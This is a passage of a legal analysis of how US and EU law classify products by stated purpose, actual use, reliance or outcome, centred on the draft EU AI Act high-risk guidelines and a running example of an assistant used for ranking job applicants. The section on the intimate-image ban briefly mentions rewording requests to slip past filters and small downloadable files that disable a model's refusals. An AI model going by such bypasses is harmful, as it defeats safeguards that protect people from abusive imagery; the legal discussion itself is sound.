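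The most recent ruling, *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24) of 2 July 2026, concerned blank hospital wristbands that the manufacturer had advertised as improving patient safety. Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device* (2026) explains that a German association against unfair competition relied on this advertising to argue that the wristbands were medical devices. The Court held that the manufacturer's presentation does not settle the question, because a device must also objectively perform a medical function, and a wristband only identifies the patient. This looks at first like a move towards substance over form.

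However, the law covers a product only if it has both a medical function and a medical purpose. A product that performs no medical function is excluded even if its maker exaggerates what it does, and a product that performs one is still excluded if it has no medical purpose. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device* advises makers of AI tools to examine each function separately. An AI scribe that writes up a consultation may be administrative, while a tool that ranks possible diagnoses is more likely to be a device.

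### Medicines by function

The EU made the label much less important for medicines. Under Article 1(2) of Directive 2001/83, which Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2025) quote, a substance is a medicine if it meets either of two tests. It is a medicine by presentation if the seller presents it as treating or preventing disease. It is a medicine by function if people may use it to restore, correct or modify the body's functions through a pharmacological, immunological or metabolic action, or to make a medical diagnosis. An inert powder is therefore a medicine under the first test if its seller claims that it treats disease. Under the second test, an active drug is still a medicine even if its seller disclaims any medical use.

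The Court of Justice applied the functional test in *Cassella-med* on 13 March 2025 (*Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)*, 2025). The sellers of a product containing D-mannose, a sugar, marketed it as a medical device for preventing cystitis and supporting its treatment. D-mannose binds reversibly to *E. coli* bacteria in the urine and stops them from clinging to human cells. The Court held that this binding is a pharmacological action, which makes the substance a medicine, according to A&O Shearman's *New CJEU ruling on the borderline between medicinal products and medical devices*.

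Use still matters under this test, but only normal use. *On How to Assess a Medicinal Product By Function* (Purnhagen, 2017) discusses a ruling on products containing a substance that has a physiological effect at a particular dose. Under that ruling, such a product is not a medicine by function if, at the strength sold and in normal conditions of use, it cannot restore, correct or modify the body's functions. A customer taking a whole packet at once therefore does not change the product's classification.

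A functional test suits substances because their effects are largely fixed when they are sold, and a laboratory can measure them. A chatbot is harder to classify this way because it may rank job applicants in one conversation and draft a birthday invitation in the next. An authority could test whether it will rank applicants on request. But if that ability were enough for classification, a capable general assistant would fall under many of the AI Act's high-risk uses at once, including some that nobody had ever used it for.

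### Chatbots that give medical advice

The FDA already faces this problem with general chatbots. In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (2025), Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested whether GPT-4 and Llama-3 would keep to the FDA's guidance for clinical decision support software that is not a medical device. Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the researchers wrote messages as a clinician might, describing a case, asking for advice and then asking for more as the patient's condition changed. They also gave the models one or more examples of answers that would not make software a device. Because the same input can produce different answers, they ran each combination five times and calculated what proportion met the criteria.

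Despite the examples, both models gave device-like advice across a broad range of clinical settings, especially in emergencies. The FDA treats emergencies as a special case in its guidance because it assumes that a clinician has no time to review the software's reasoning properly. In a case of likely cardiac arrest, both models recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. But both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter.

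The experiment shows that a product's behaviour can differ from its developer's instruction. That matters under objective intent, where design is evidence of purpose. It matters less under the German test, because a general chatbot has many non-medical uses and it would be hard to call its maker's exclusion of medical uses arbitrary. The cases were invented and both models are now old, so the experiment cannot show how today's chatbots behave or how often doctors consult them.

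The FDA has since loosened its approach. In January 2026, alongside the wellness guidance, it revised its guidance on clinical decision software. Boubker, in *Digital Health Policy*, says the two documents together relax restrictions on wearables and AI decision-making tools. That month OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses people's medical records to explain test results and help them prepare for appointments. OpenAI says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

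The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argues that OpenAI's disclaimer should not protect it. Martin and Peile say that the FDA leaves health chatbots unregulated, although its rule lets it consider a product's design and the maker's knowledge of how people actually use it. They assume that people will ask a chatbot about a lingering cough to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor. They argue that if OpenAI has not built safeguards against this, the omission is part of the design and therefore evidence of intent.

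This argument goes further than the WHOOP letter. WHOOP's feature produced one kind of output, which the FDA considered medical in itself, whereas a chatbot's output depends on the question. If a lack of safeguards proved intent, almost any general tool could become a device once its maker foresaw medical use. The argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for an ordinary chatbot, because OpenAI built it around health records. A literature review, *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same mismatch more generally. Developers say that general models are not for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly uses them for decisions about health.

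### Use that the maker did not encourage

The four sets of rules treat unprompted departures from the label differently.

| Product | What decides its class | Effect of unprompted use outside the label |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised US drug or device, used by health care providers | Objective intent | The maker's knowledge alone is not enough, but it counts alongside other evidence |
| Unauthorised US consumer product | Objective intent | The 2021 protection does not apply, and the FDA may cite the use as evidence |
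| EU medical device | The maker's purpose and an objective medical function | None, if the maker's exclusion is clear and not arbitrary |
| EU medicine by function | The substance's effect in normal use | Usually none, because the label did not decide the class |

These rules give different results when applied by analogy to the assistant in the running example, whose terms exclude recruitment although 4,000 employers use it to rank applicants. Under the German test, the exclusion would very probably hold because the assistant has many other uses. Under objective intent, the provider's knowledge of the 4,000 employers would support a case against the provider, but an authority would have a much stronger case if it could show something the provider had done, such as adding a template for scoring CVs. Only a functional test would make the assistant high-risk without any such evidence, and it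 would do so even if no employer used the assistant to rank applicants.

The case is harder when a provider keeps the exclusion in its terms but knowingly sells the assistant to a recruitment agency. Under the FDA's approach, the circumstances of that sale could count as evidence of intent. In the EU, Covington noted that *Brain Products* left open the equivalent question of whether a product is a medical device when its manufacturer sells it to a hospital for a medical purpose, contrary to its label.

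## Laws that classify by actual use, reliance or outcome

Under most drug and medical device rules, a regulator who wants to set aside a seller's stated purpose must point to something else the seller said or did. Other laws depend on facts the seller may not control: whether employers use a background report in hiring, how heavily a bank relies on a credit score, what images a system will produce on request, or how many people use a search function. Who causes such a fact matters for an override. The 4,000 employers in the running example rank applicants even though the provider doesn't want them to, so a rule that depends on the provider's own conduct is only a partial precedent.

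### Background reports used in hiring

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970 to regulate companies that compile files on people and sell them to lenders, insurers and employers. Under the Act, such a file is a consumer report only if it bears on something like a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of life and is "used or expected to be used or collected" as a factor in deciding whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance or a job.

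A company that supplies consumer reports is a consumer reporting agency. It must verify who its customers are and why they want a report, follow reasonable procedures to keep the information accurate, and tell customers what their own duties are. For example, an employer that rejects someone because of a report must tell that person.

The word "used" refers to what customers do, while "expected" and "collected" concern the seller. Customers' use alone does not turn a file into a consumer report, although the word "used" would allow that if read by itself. The report must also come from a consumer reporting agency, which the Act defines as a company that assembles or evaluates information "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". The seller's purpose therefore matters even when the file is classified by how customers use it.

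Two companies tried to use disclaimers to avoid coverage by the Act. Spokeo, a data broker in California, combined information from social networks and hundreds of other sources into profiles of individuals. In 2010 it changed its terms of service to state that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers could not use its profiles for purposes covered by the FCRA. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, did not accept the disclaimer.

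In *United States of America v. Spokeo, Inc* (2012), the U.S. Department of Justice alleged on the FTC's behalf that Spokeo had courted recruiters since at least 2008 through a "recruiters" tab on its home page, special subscriptions for personnel departments, and purchased advertising keywords related to employment background checks. According to the complaint, Spokeo later changed its terms but did not cut off these customers or make sure that they had stopped using the profiles for hiring. The company paid $800,000 to settle the case, according to the FTC, without admitting a violation.

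Filiquarian Publishing sold 99-cent phone apps for searching criminal records. The company stated in disclaimers that the apps were not for screening job applicants and that anyone who used them that way was solely responsible for complying with the Act. But it aimed one of its advertisements at people who were hiring somebody and wanted to find out quickly if that person had a record. The FTC alleged in January 2013 that the disclaimers did not protect the company, because it had advertised its reports for employment purposes and expected that customers could use them that way. Filiquarian also settled without an admission.

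Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the disclaimers. Both had also invited the use they disclaimed. The AI Act might well produce the same result on such facts, since promotional materials help define a system's intended purpose. The cases are therefore weak evidence that customers can change a product's legal status on their own.

The FTC has taken a broader position in warning letters. In 2012 it told the developers of six apps that they had to comply if they had "reason to believe" that customers were using their reports for employment or other covered purposes, even if a disclaimer on their website prohibited it. Under this view, a seller that never marketed to employers could acquire duties by learning that employers used its reports, much as drug companies feared under the FDA's old rule on off-label use. But a warning letter gives only the agency's view of the law. The FTC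 has also explained that one way to establish what a company had reason to believe is to look at its own conduct, specifically its advertisements.

### The lawsuit against Eightfold

A pending case may show how far the FCRA applies to AI hiring software. On 20 January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, which scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" in a job. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), they allege that the company uses social media profiles, location data and online tracking as well as the application, and that employers often reject low-ranked applicants before a person looks at their applications. They argue that the scores are consumer reports, so applicants should have had the chance to see and correct them. This argument does not require them to prove that the scores are biased.

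Eightfold sells its software for hiring, so it cannot easily argue that employers are misusing it. Instead, it disputes its own role, describing itself as a software company whose customers use its product internally, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) summarises a later brief in which the company denied that it compiles dossiers from third-party sources or sells reports.

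The case moved from California state court to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) went to press in about September. She must decide whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and whether its scores are consumer reports. She must also consider an exemption for information that comes solely from a company's own dealings with the consumer.

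The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal agency that enforces the Act, supported the plaintiffs' reading in 2024. Its guidance suggested that a developer could be "assembling" or "evaluating" information if the scores it produced for an employer used data from other sources. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but the statute has not changed.

Eightfold's argument has some support in *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae did not become a consumer reporting agency by licensing software that lenders used to assess borrowers. The court reasoned that the lenders were doing the assessing.

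If that reasoning protects Eightfold, the provider in the running example would have an even stronger defence, because employers paste in the CVs themselves. If Eightfold loses because it adds outside data, the provider could still argue that its assistant ranks applicants using only what employers give it. That defence would be weaker if the assistant also searched the web for each applicant.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

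The Court of Justice of the EU came closer to classifying a product by its customers' conduct in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman identified as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA provided negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal the factors it used or their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

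The answer mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If SCHUFA's account was correct, it processed data automatically but decided nothing, while the lender made a decision in which an employee might take part. Neither company would then clearly have made a decision based solely on automated processing.

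The Court considered the conditions in turn. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was plainly automated and amounted to profiling. On the score's effect, the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan application in almost all cases. The score therefore significantly affected the applicant, even though a bank formally issued the refusal.

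The Court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. One reason was the risk that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Applicants have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If SCHUFA had made no decision, as it argued, it would not owe them this information, and the bank would generally be unable to provide it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

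The Court's concern about circumvention resembles the tax cases, but the Court interpreted Article 22 in light of its purpose and did not ask whether SCHUFA had arranged its business to avoid it. A supplier that only calculates a score and passes it on can therefore come under the rule if the lender relies on that score, even if the supplier never intended to avoid the rule.

The same score can therefore have a different legal status depending on which lender uses it. Suppose one bank rejects 98 of every 100 applicants who score below 90, and a second rejects 40 of every 100 after looking at their payslips and savings. The first bank very probably draws strongly on the score, but the second may not. The Court gave no percentage, and SCHUFA may not be able to tell from its own records which kind of bank a customer is. Yet where lenders draw strongly on its scores, SCHUFA needs a legal ground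 for making automated decisions, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards.

*SCHUFA* is a limited precedent for an override, for two reasons. The banks used the scores for the purpose SCHUFA sold them for, whereas the 4,000 employers are doing something their provider has forbidden. The GDPR also doesn't define "decision", so the Court could read the term broadly, whereas the AI Act defines "intended purpose" by reference to the provider's own materials.

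The ruling may still help the applicants. If an employer interviews only the ten people the assistant ranks highest, the ranking could count as an automated decision about everyone else. The employer would normally be the company responsible under the GDPR because it is using the assistant for its own recruitment, whereas SCHUFA produced scores on its own account. The applicants would have rights against the employer, but the assistant's class under the AI Act would stay the same.

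### Images a system was never meant to make

Article 5(1a) of the AI Act, part of the new ban on intimate images, covers some systems that were never intended for the prohibited purpose. It also applies to child sexual abuse material. A provider may not place a system on the market if producing such material is its intended purpose. If the system is intended for something else, the ban applies only where all of the following are true:

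- the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the prohibited material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome;
- a user can obtain that outcome without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Elsewhere in the Act, foreseeability concerns what people will do with a system. Here it also concerns what the system will produce, and "reproducible" excludes one-off results. For example, a tester might upload a photograph of a clothed colleague, who has not consented to an intimate image, to an editor sold for product photography and ask it to undress her. If the editor produces an intimate image in 18 of 20 attempts, the outcome is clearly reproducible, but one such image in 5,000 attempts that nobody can produce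 again probably is not. The Act sets no success rate, so authorities will have to decide the cases in between.

An authority can establish this by testing the system, without showing that any customer has made such an image. Testing for child abuse material raises a legal problem, because producing it is normally a crime. Under recital 13 of the European Union's amending regulation, the ban does not prevent legitimate attempts to produce the material in order to check whether a system complies.

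The condition on technical modification protects developers from responsibility for what others turn their systems into. If someone downloads an openly released image model and retrains it on pornography, the original provider would usually have a good defence. But rewording a request to get past a filter does not modify the system, and under recital 12 providers should allow for foreseeable tricks of this kind. It is less clear how the rule applies to a small file that users can download to disable a model's refusals, since installing it may take only a minute but does alter the system.

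A system that meets the first two conditions is still lawful if its safeguards are adequate. The recital's examples include removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and responding to complaints. Under the recital, preventive measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it. The article is stricter and requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, so a provider whose filter stops most but not all attempts would be unwise to rely on the recital alone.

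Observed use matters to the test because providers have a duty to correct misuse. If users of the photography editor find a way round its filter and the provider closes the gap within days, the safeguards have probably worked. If the provider receives reports for months and does nothing, the same gap becomes strong evidence against it. How much a provider must do depends partly on how it distributes the system. A company that runs its editor on a website can monitor misuse, within the limits of privacy law, and change the filter for everyone at once. A developer that has released a model for download has fewer ways to correct the copies people already have.

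A provider breaks the Article 5 ban only through its own conduct, by building a system that produces the prohibited material and failing to add adequate safeguards. Deployers break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making that material. An advertising agency that edits shampoo photographs with an inadequately protected system therefore does not breach Article 5, although the system's provider does.

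In Article 5(1a), EU legislators looked beyond declared purpose, so it is a possible model for an override. But the article deals with material that almost nobody has a lawful reason to make. An employer may lawfully use AI to rank applicants, and the AI Act regulates this use but does not try to prevent it. Adding safeguards can also take an image editor outside the ban, whereas a recruitment system remains high-risk however good its safeguards are.

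### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, bases its heaviest duties on actual use, applying them to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks that ChatGPT poses to minors, fundamental rights and elections.

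ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million users, roughly three and a half times the DSA's threshold for a "very large" search engine. The number of users determined its size category, but ChatGPT counted as a search engine because OpenAI had added a function for searching the web. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. A chatbot without that function would not have qualified merely because many people asked it questions they might otherwise have typed into Google.

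OpenAI published the user figure itself. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the company's transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024. The Commission therefore only had to move an acknowledged search engine into the class for very large ones, not override a contested label. This designation also affects which authority supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act.

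It is harder to determine which parts of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Only some of its users use the search function, and an ordinary conversation need not involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but does not seem to have separated its functions in the designation. They think OpenAI may also have to assess the risks of the chat function, as a system related to search, but this is not settled. The assistant in the running example would raise the same difficulty. If an authority used an override to reclassify it because of the 0.5% of traffic that concerns recruitment, the authority would have to decide whether the high-risk duties applied to the other 99.5%.

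Zalando, an online fashion retailer, contested its size-based designation under the DSA. It had reported more than 83 million monthly users but argued that far fewer should count, because only its sales for other merchants made it a platform. In September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the designation. Because Zalando could not show which users had seen only its own goods, the Commission was entitled to count them all.

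A user threshold suits the DSA because its additional duties concern risks that grow with audience size. It would suit recruitment less well, since an applicant whom the assistant wrongly ranks last is no better off if only a few employers use it to rank applicants. One advantage of a user count is that a system can leave a class as well as enter it. Under the DSA, the Commission must end a designation if a service stays below 45 million users for a full year.

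## When broad marketing counts as a high-risk purpose

The AI Act has no user threshold for high-risk systems, but the European Commission has proposed that providers should be responsible for the impression their marketing gives. The proposal is in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published on 19 May 2026. Article 6(5) of the Act required such guidelines, with practical examples, by 2 February. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the Commission wanted time to take in more feedback, and the delay was a key reason the 2026 amending regulation moved so fast.

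The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it will need to document its reasons.

### The two rules in paragraph 12

Most of the draft leaves classification to the provider's stated purpose. In paragraph 77, the European Commission equates a system's intended use with its intended purpose "as defined by the provider". Under paragraph 70, nothing else decides whether a system falls within Annex III. Paragraph 12 deals with how to read the provider's definition when a system has several purposes or is a general-purpose AI system. It contains two rules:

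- If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable, and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, authorities should treat its intended purpose as including those uses. This applies "in particular" where the system can feasibly perform them and they are reasonably foreseeable.
- If a provider excludes a use in its terms of service, the exclusion fails where the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning "effectively provides for or promotes" that use.

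A purpose attributed to a provider in either way is a deemed purpose. The relevant materials include contracts, terms of service and usage policies. Article 3(12) does not name any of these, although an authority could treat them as "statements". Including them helps providers, who usually put their exclusions in the terms.

The European Commission also wants providers to describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently across all their materials. A sentence such as "not for high-risk uses under the AI Act" would probably not be concrete enough, because a customer would have to look up Annex III to learn that those uses include ranking job applicants. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says the result is effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it may be hard to rebut.

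### Three ways to market the same assistant

The following versions of the running example differ only in the provider's materials. In each, 4,000 of the provider's 200,000 business customers use the assistant to rank job applicants.

Suppose first that the provider states no limits. Its website offers "one assistant for every team and every task", and its terms do not mention recruitment. The rule on broad presentation applies because ranking applicants is feasible and easy to foresee. This holds even if the employers read every CV themselves afterwards, because under paragraph 254 a system evaluates candidates if it appreciably influences the decision, for example by producing a shortlist.

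The assistant would therefore have been high-risk on the day it went on sale, before any employer had used it to rank applicants. Its deemed purpose would also extend beyond recruitment to marking exams and assessing creditworthiness. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* notes that Annex III also covers systems intended to influence elections. The provider would have to test the assistant and document its accuracy for each of these purposes. Read literally, the Act would also impose the duties of a high-risk deployer on the 196,000 customers who never rank an applicant. Few providers would accept this if they could avoid it by writing an exclusion.

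In another version, the provider's terms forbid using the assistant for recruitment, but its sales page describes a personnel manager who cut 300 applications to a shortlist of ten in an afternoon. The exclusion fails because the provider is promoting the use it has forbidden, as Spokeo and Filiquarian allegedly did in the United States. The 4,000 employers are again irrelevant, and the provider could fix this by deleting the story and anything else that promotes ranking.

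Real sales pages are often less clear. A page might recommend the assistant "for HR teams", whose work includes scheduling interviews and sending acknowledgements. The Commission exempts tools made only for those tasks. Another page might offer 200 sample prompts, one of which compares CVs. The rule refers both to "examples" and to the "overall presentation", so it is uncertain whether one sample in 200 would be enough. None of the draft's roughly twenty examples of recruitment tools is a general assistant with mixed messages in its marketing.

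Finally, suppose the provider expressly excludes ranking job applicants in its terms, instructions, technical documentation and sales material, and nothing it publishes suggests otherwise, but the 4,000 employers rank applicants anyway. Neither rule applies, because the provider has set a consistent limit and does not promote the excluded use. Under paragraph 77, a system whose intended purpose does not include an Annex III use "cannot be classified as high-risk" under Article 6(2). The number of customers who use the system to rank applicants does not change this result.

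A deemed purpose therefore falls short of an override. In the first two versions, the authority disregards the provider's silence or exclusion because of other things the provider has published. An override would disregard a sincere and consistent exclusion because of what customers do. Observed use can still help an authority under paragraph 12, since 4,000 employers doing the same thing would be a good reason to look for a template or sales pitch that encouraged them. But if the authority finds nothing, the assistant stays outside the high-risk class, even though it ranks applicants the same way in all three versions.

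### Stronger readings of the draft

Some lawyers read the draft as going further. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) summarises it as classification by "function not form" and concludes that a description will not protect a provider if it does not match what the system does in practice. DLA Piper reads the employment chapter as testing a system's impact where it is deployed, rather than its stated purpose. These readings fit a CV-scoring product labelled a "workflow aid", but not a general assistant with a consistent exclusion of high-risk uses, because paragraphs 70 and 77 make the intended purpose decisive.

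Paragraph 258 of the draft uses the phrase "substance over form", but for a narrower point. Annex III covers systems intended for decisions about promotion, dismissal and the terms of people's work, and the Commission wants "decisions" to include those that a manager formally takes while relying significantly on the system's output. This is close to the Court's reasoning about credit scores in *SCHUFA*. The Commission's reading widens the range of high-risk uses but doesn't change whose purpose counts.

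A footnote about tenders comes closer to a test of actual use. A tool intended for comparing bids is not high-risk merely because it could assess a bid from a self-employed person. It stays outside the high-risk class, however, only if its use does not result in a "de facto selection" of the person instead of the proposal. Taken literally, this makes the tool's class depend on what happens after the sale. But a footnote in non-binding guidelines is a weak basis for reclassifying a tool by its use, especially as the footnote conflicts with paragraph 77 unless it refers only to what the provider designed the tool to do.

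The Commission also tries to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk class by dividing a system into parts. For example, a company might sell one module to extract skills from CVs, another to compare them with a job description and a third to sort the results. Under paragraph 75, authorities should assess the three together if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. This approach resembles the step transaction doctrine in tax law. The combination must still be intended for an Annex III use, so paragraph 75 would not cover the assistant whose provider consistently limits it to other uses.

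### Foreseeable use and intended use

The main legal objection to paragraph 12 concerns its reference to foreseeability. The European Commission notes in paragraph 10 that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Yet in paragraph 12 it includes high-risk uses in the intended purpose "in particular" where they are reasonably foreseeable. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry objected in its consultation response of 20 July 2026 that this makes intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse difficult to distinguish. It added that uses evolve and that companies cannot define them in advance for every hypothetical scenario.

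The best reply is that the provider's broad offer, rather than foreseeability, makes the use part of the intended purpose. An employer who ranks applicants with an assistant sold "for every task" is using it as the provider offered it, so the ranking is not misuse. Similarly, a removal firm that advertises that it will move anything has offered to move pianos, even if it never mentions them. Foreseeability then limits what the general offer covers. A text-only assistant is not intended to identify faces in a crowd, however broad its slogan. If the provider has consistently excluded a use, it no longer matters whether the use was foreseeable.

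This reply explains the results in all three versions, but it does not quite fit the Commission's wording. "In particular" introduces a typical case, not a condition, so on a literal reading a broad slogan could cover high-risk uses that nobody could have foreseen. If the Commission replaced "in particular" with "only", the rule would clearly be limited to foreseeable uses.

The word "specified" in Article 3(12) is a harder problem for the Commission. A provider could argue that "every task" does not specify recruitment, let alone its context and conditions, and could cite *Snitem*, in which the Court of Justice required the purpose of medical software to be specifically medical. The argument is serious because the AI Act closely follows medical device law here.

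Article 25 supports the Commission's position because it refers to a general-purpose AI system that "has not been classified as high-risk", which implies that such a system can be high-risk from the start. Few would be if providers could avoid the classification by never naming a use. This inference is reasonable, but it does not prove that a provider's silence about uses is enough to make a system high-risk. The rule on contradicted exclusions is much easier to defend, since Article 3(12) expressly includes promotional materials and the rule does not depend on foreseeability.

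### Who determines a safety function

Providers can also cite recital 7 of the European Union's 2026 amending regulation, which was adopted seven weeks after the Commission published its draft. Under the recital, the provider determines whether a system is intended to have a safety function. Systems intended solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance have none. The legislators said they narrowed the definition because the old one could extend the high-risk class further than the risks justified.

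The recital does not directly contradict paragraph 12. The provider determines the purpose under Article 3(12) too, and paragraph 12 is about which of the provider's statements count when they are broad or inconsistent. But the recital shows that the legislators still regarded intended purpose as the provider's choice and were worried about classifying too many systems as high-risk.

They also kept the separate test under which a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. Freshfields gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it may be a safety component if a failure could produce carbon monoxide. An authority can classify it as one without attributing a new purpose to the provider.

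Annex III has no equivalent test for recruitment, although the Act has one for safety components and another, based on foreseeable outcomes, for the ban on intimate images. A court could infer that the legislators would have written one for Annex III if they had wanted foreseeability to determine a system's class. This inference would count against the foreseeability sentence in paragraph 12, and more strongly against an override based on the existing text.

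### Reactions to the draft

The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. Borak (2026) reports in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups feared the guidelines would classify too many systems, including general-purpose AI, as high-risk.

The most detailed criticism of paragraph 12 came from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents business software companies. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA argued that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. It asked the Commission to give weight to limits in contracts and usage policies, and to show with examples when such limits are consistent enough. It also argued that providers may be unable to see or control what their customers do, so a customer that puts a general system to a high-risk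 use should take over the provider's duties under Article 25.

The request for examples is reasonable, because the draft offers little on mixed marketing. But BSA also proposed that a system should not count as high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as not specifically designed for particular high-risk uses. Such a statement is much weaker than excluding those uses. The provider with the "every task" slogan could add that it had not designed the assistant specifically for recruitment, continue to welcome employers who rank applicants, and stay outside the high-risk class.

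In September, BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argued that the Commission was turning a test of intended purpose into a "capability test". On BSA's reading, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider prevents every foreseeable high-risk use, which no provider can do. This overstates the rule, because paragraph 12 requires a provider to limit or exclude those uses consistently in its materials, but not to make them technically impossible.

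One of the Commission's examples is also evidence against BSA's reading. A tool that compares a CV with a job description and suggests improvements is outside Annex III if it is intended for candidates, but a tool that makes much the same comparison to score applicants for employers is high-risk. The tools may have almost identical capabilities, and they differ mainly in which users their providers intend them for.

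BSA has a better case on paragraph 90. A component that performs only a narrow procedural task loses its exemption under this paragraph if it is part of a larger system that materially influences decisions about individuals. BSA objects that this could impose high-risk duties on the component's developer because of what another company built with it. The paragraph affects only components already intended for an Annex III use, since others need no exemption. Even so, the Commission should make clear that the duties fall on the company that assembles the larger system.

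BSA asked the Commission to delete the sentence on feasible and foreseeable uses. Deleting it would answer the objection about misuse but would not change the result in any of the three versions of the example. The assistant with no stated limits would still be broadly presented, and the sales page in the second version would still contradict the terms. The German Chamber instead asked for sample wording and a checklist of what a description of intended purpose must contain. It also wanted companies that describe their systems honestly to be able to rely on their own assessments, with penalties only for deliberate misrepresentation.

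The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society group, pressed mostly in the other direction. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, it wanted Annex III read neither too broadly nor too narrowly, but criticised several exclusions as based on too narrow a reading. It also argued that some examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk class, although people may rely too heavily on its output. It accepted that a deployment of general-purpose AI can be high-risk even if the original provider did not intend it, and asked the Commission to specify when the deployer then takes on the provider's duties. On this point, CDT Europe and BSA both focused on the deployer.

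According to Secure Privacy, the Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December, when the only published wording of paragraph 12 was still the draft of 19 May.

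## How EU authorities can overturn a provider's classification

An authority must apply the guidelines to a particular system before that system is reclassified. Article 80 of the AI Act sets out the only procedure specifically for correcting a provider's classification, though authorities might try to use some broader powers under the Act for the same purpose. Since the 2026 amendments, the responsible authority would often be the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models and many of the systems built on them.

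### The Article 80 procedure

Article 80 applies to a provider that has relied on Article 6(3), the exemption for Annex III systems that do only a modest job and pose no significant risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 80*, the procedure has these steps:

1. A market surveillance authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that an exempted system is in fact high-risk. It must then evaluate the system.
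2. The authority applies the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines.
3. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and may set a deadline.
4. The provider must correct every copy of the system that it has supplied in the EU. If people also use the system in other member states, the authority informs the Commission and those states.
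5. If the provider misses the deadline, it faces a fine, and the authority must restrict the system or take it off the national market. That measure counts as justified unless another country's authority or the Commission objects within three months.

The guidelines carry more weight here than their non-binding status suggests, because the authority must base its evaluation on them.

Observed use can also help the authority. Suppose a company sells a tool that groups CVs by occupation and registers it as performing a narrow procedural task. Inspectors visit 40 employers and find that 30 reject everyone outside one group without opening their CVs. This is good evidence that the tool materially influences hiring decisions, although the provider could reply that it intended the tool only for sorting. Reclassifying the tool would not be an override, because the provider has already accepted that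 the tool has an Annex III purpose.

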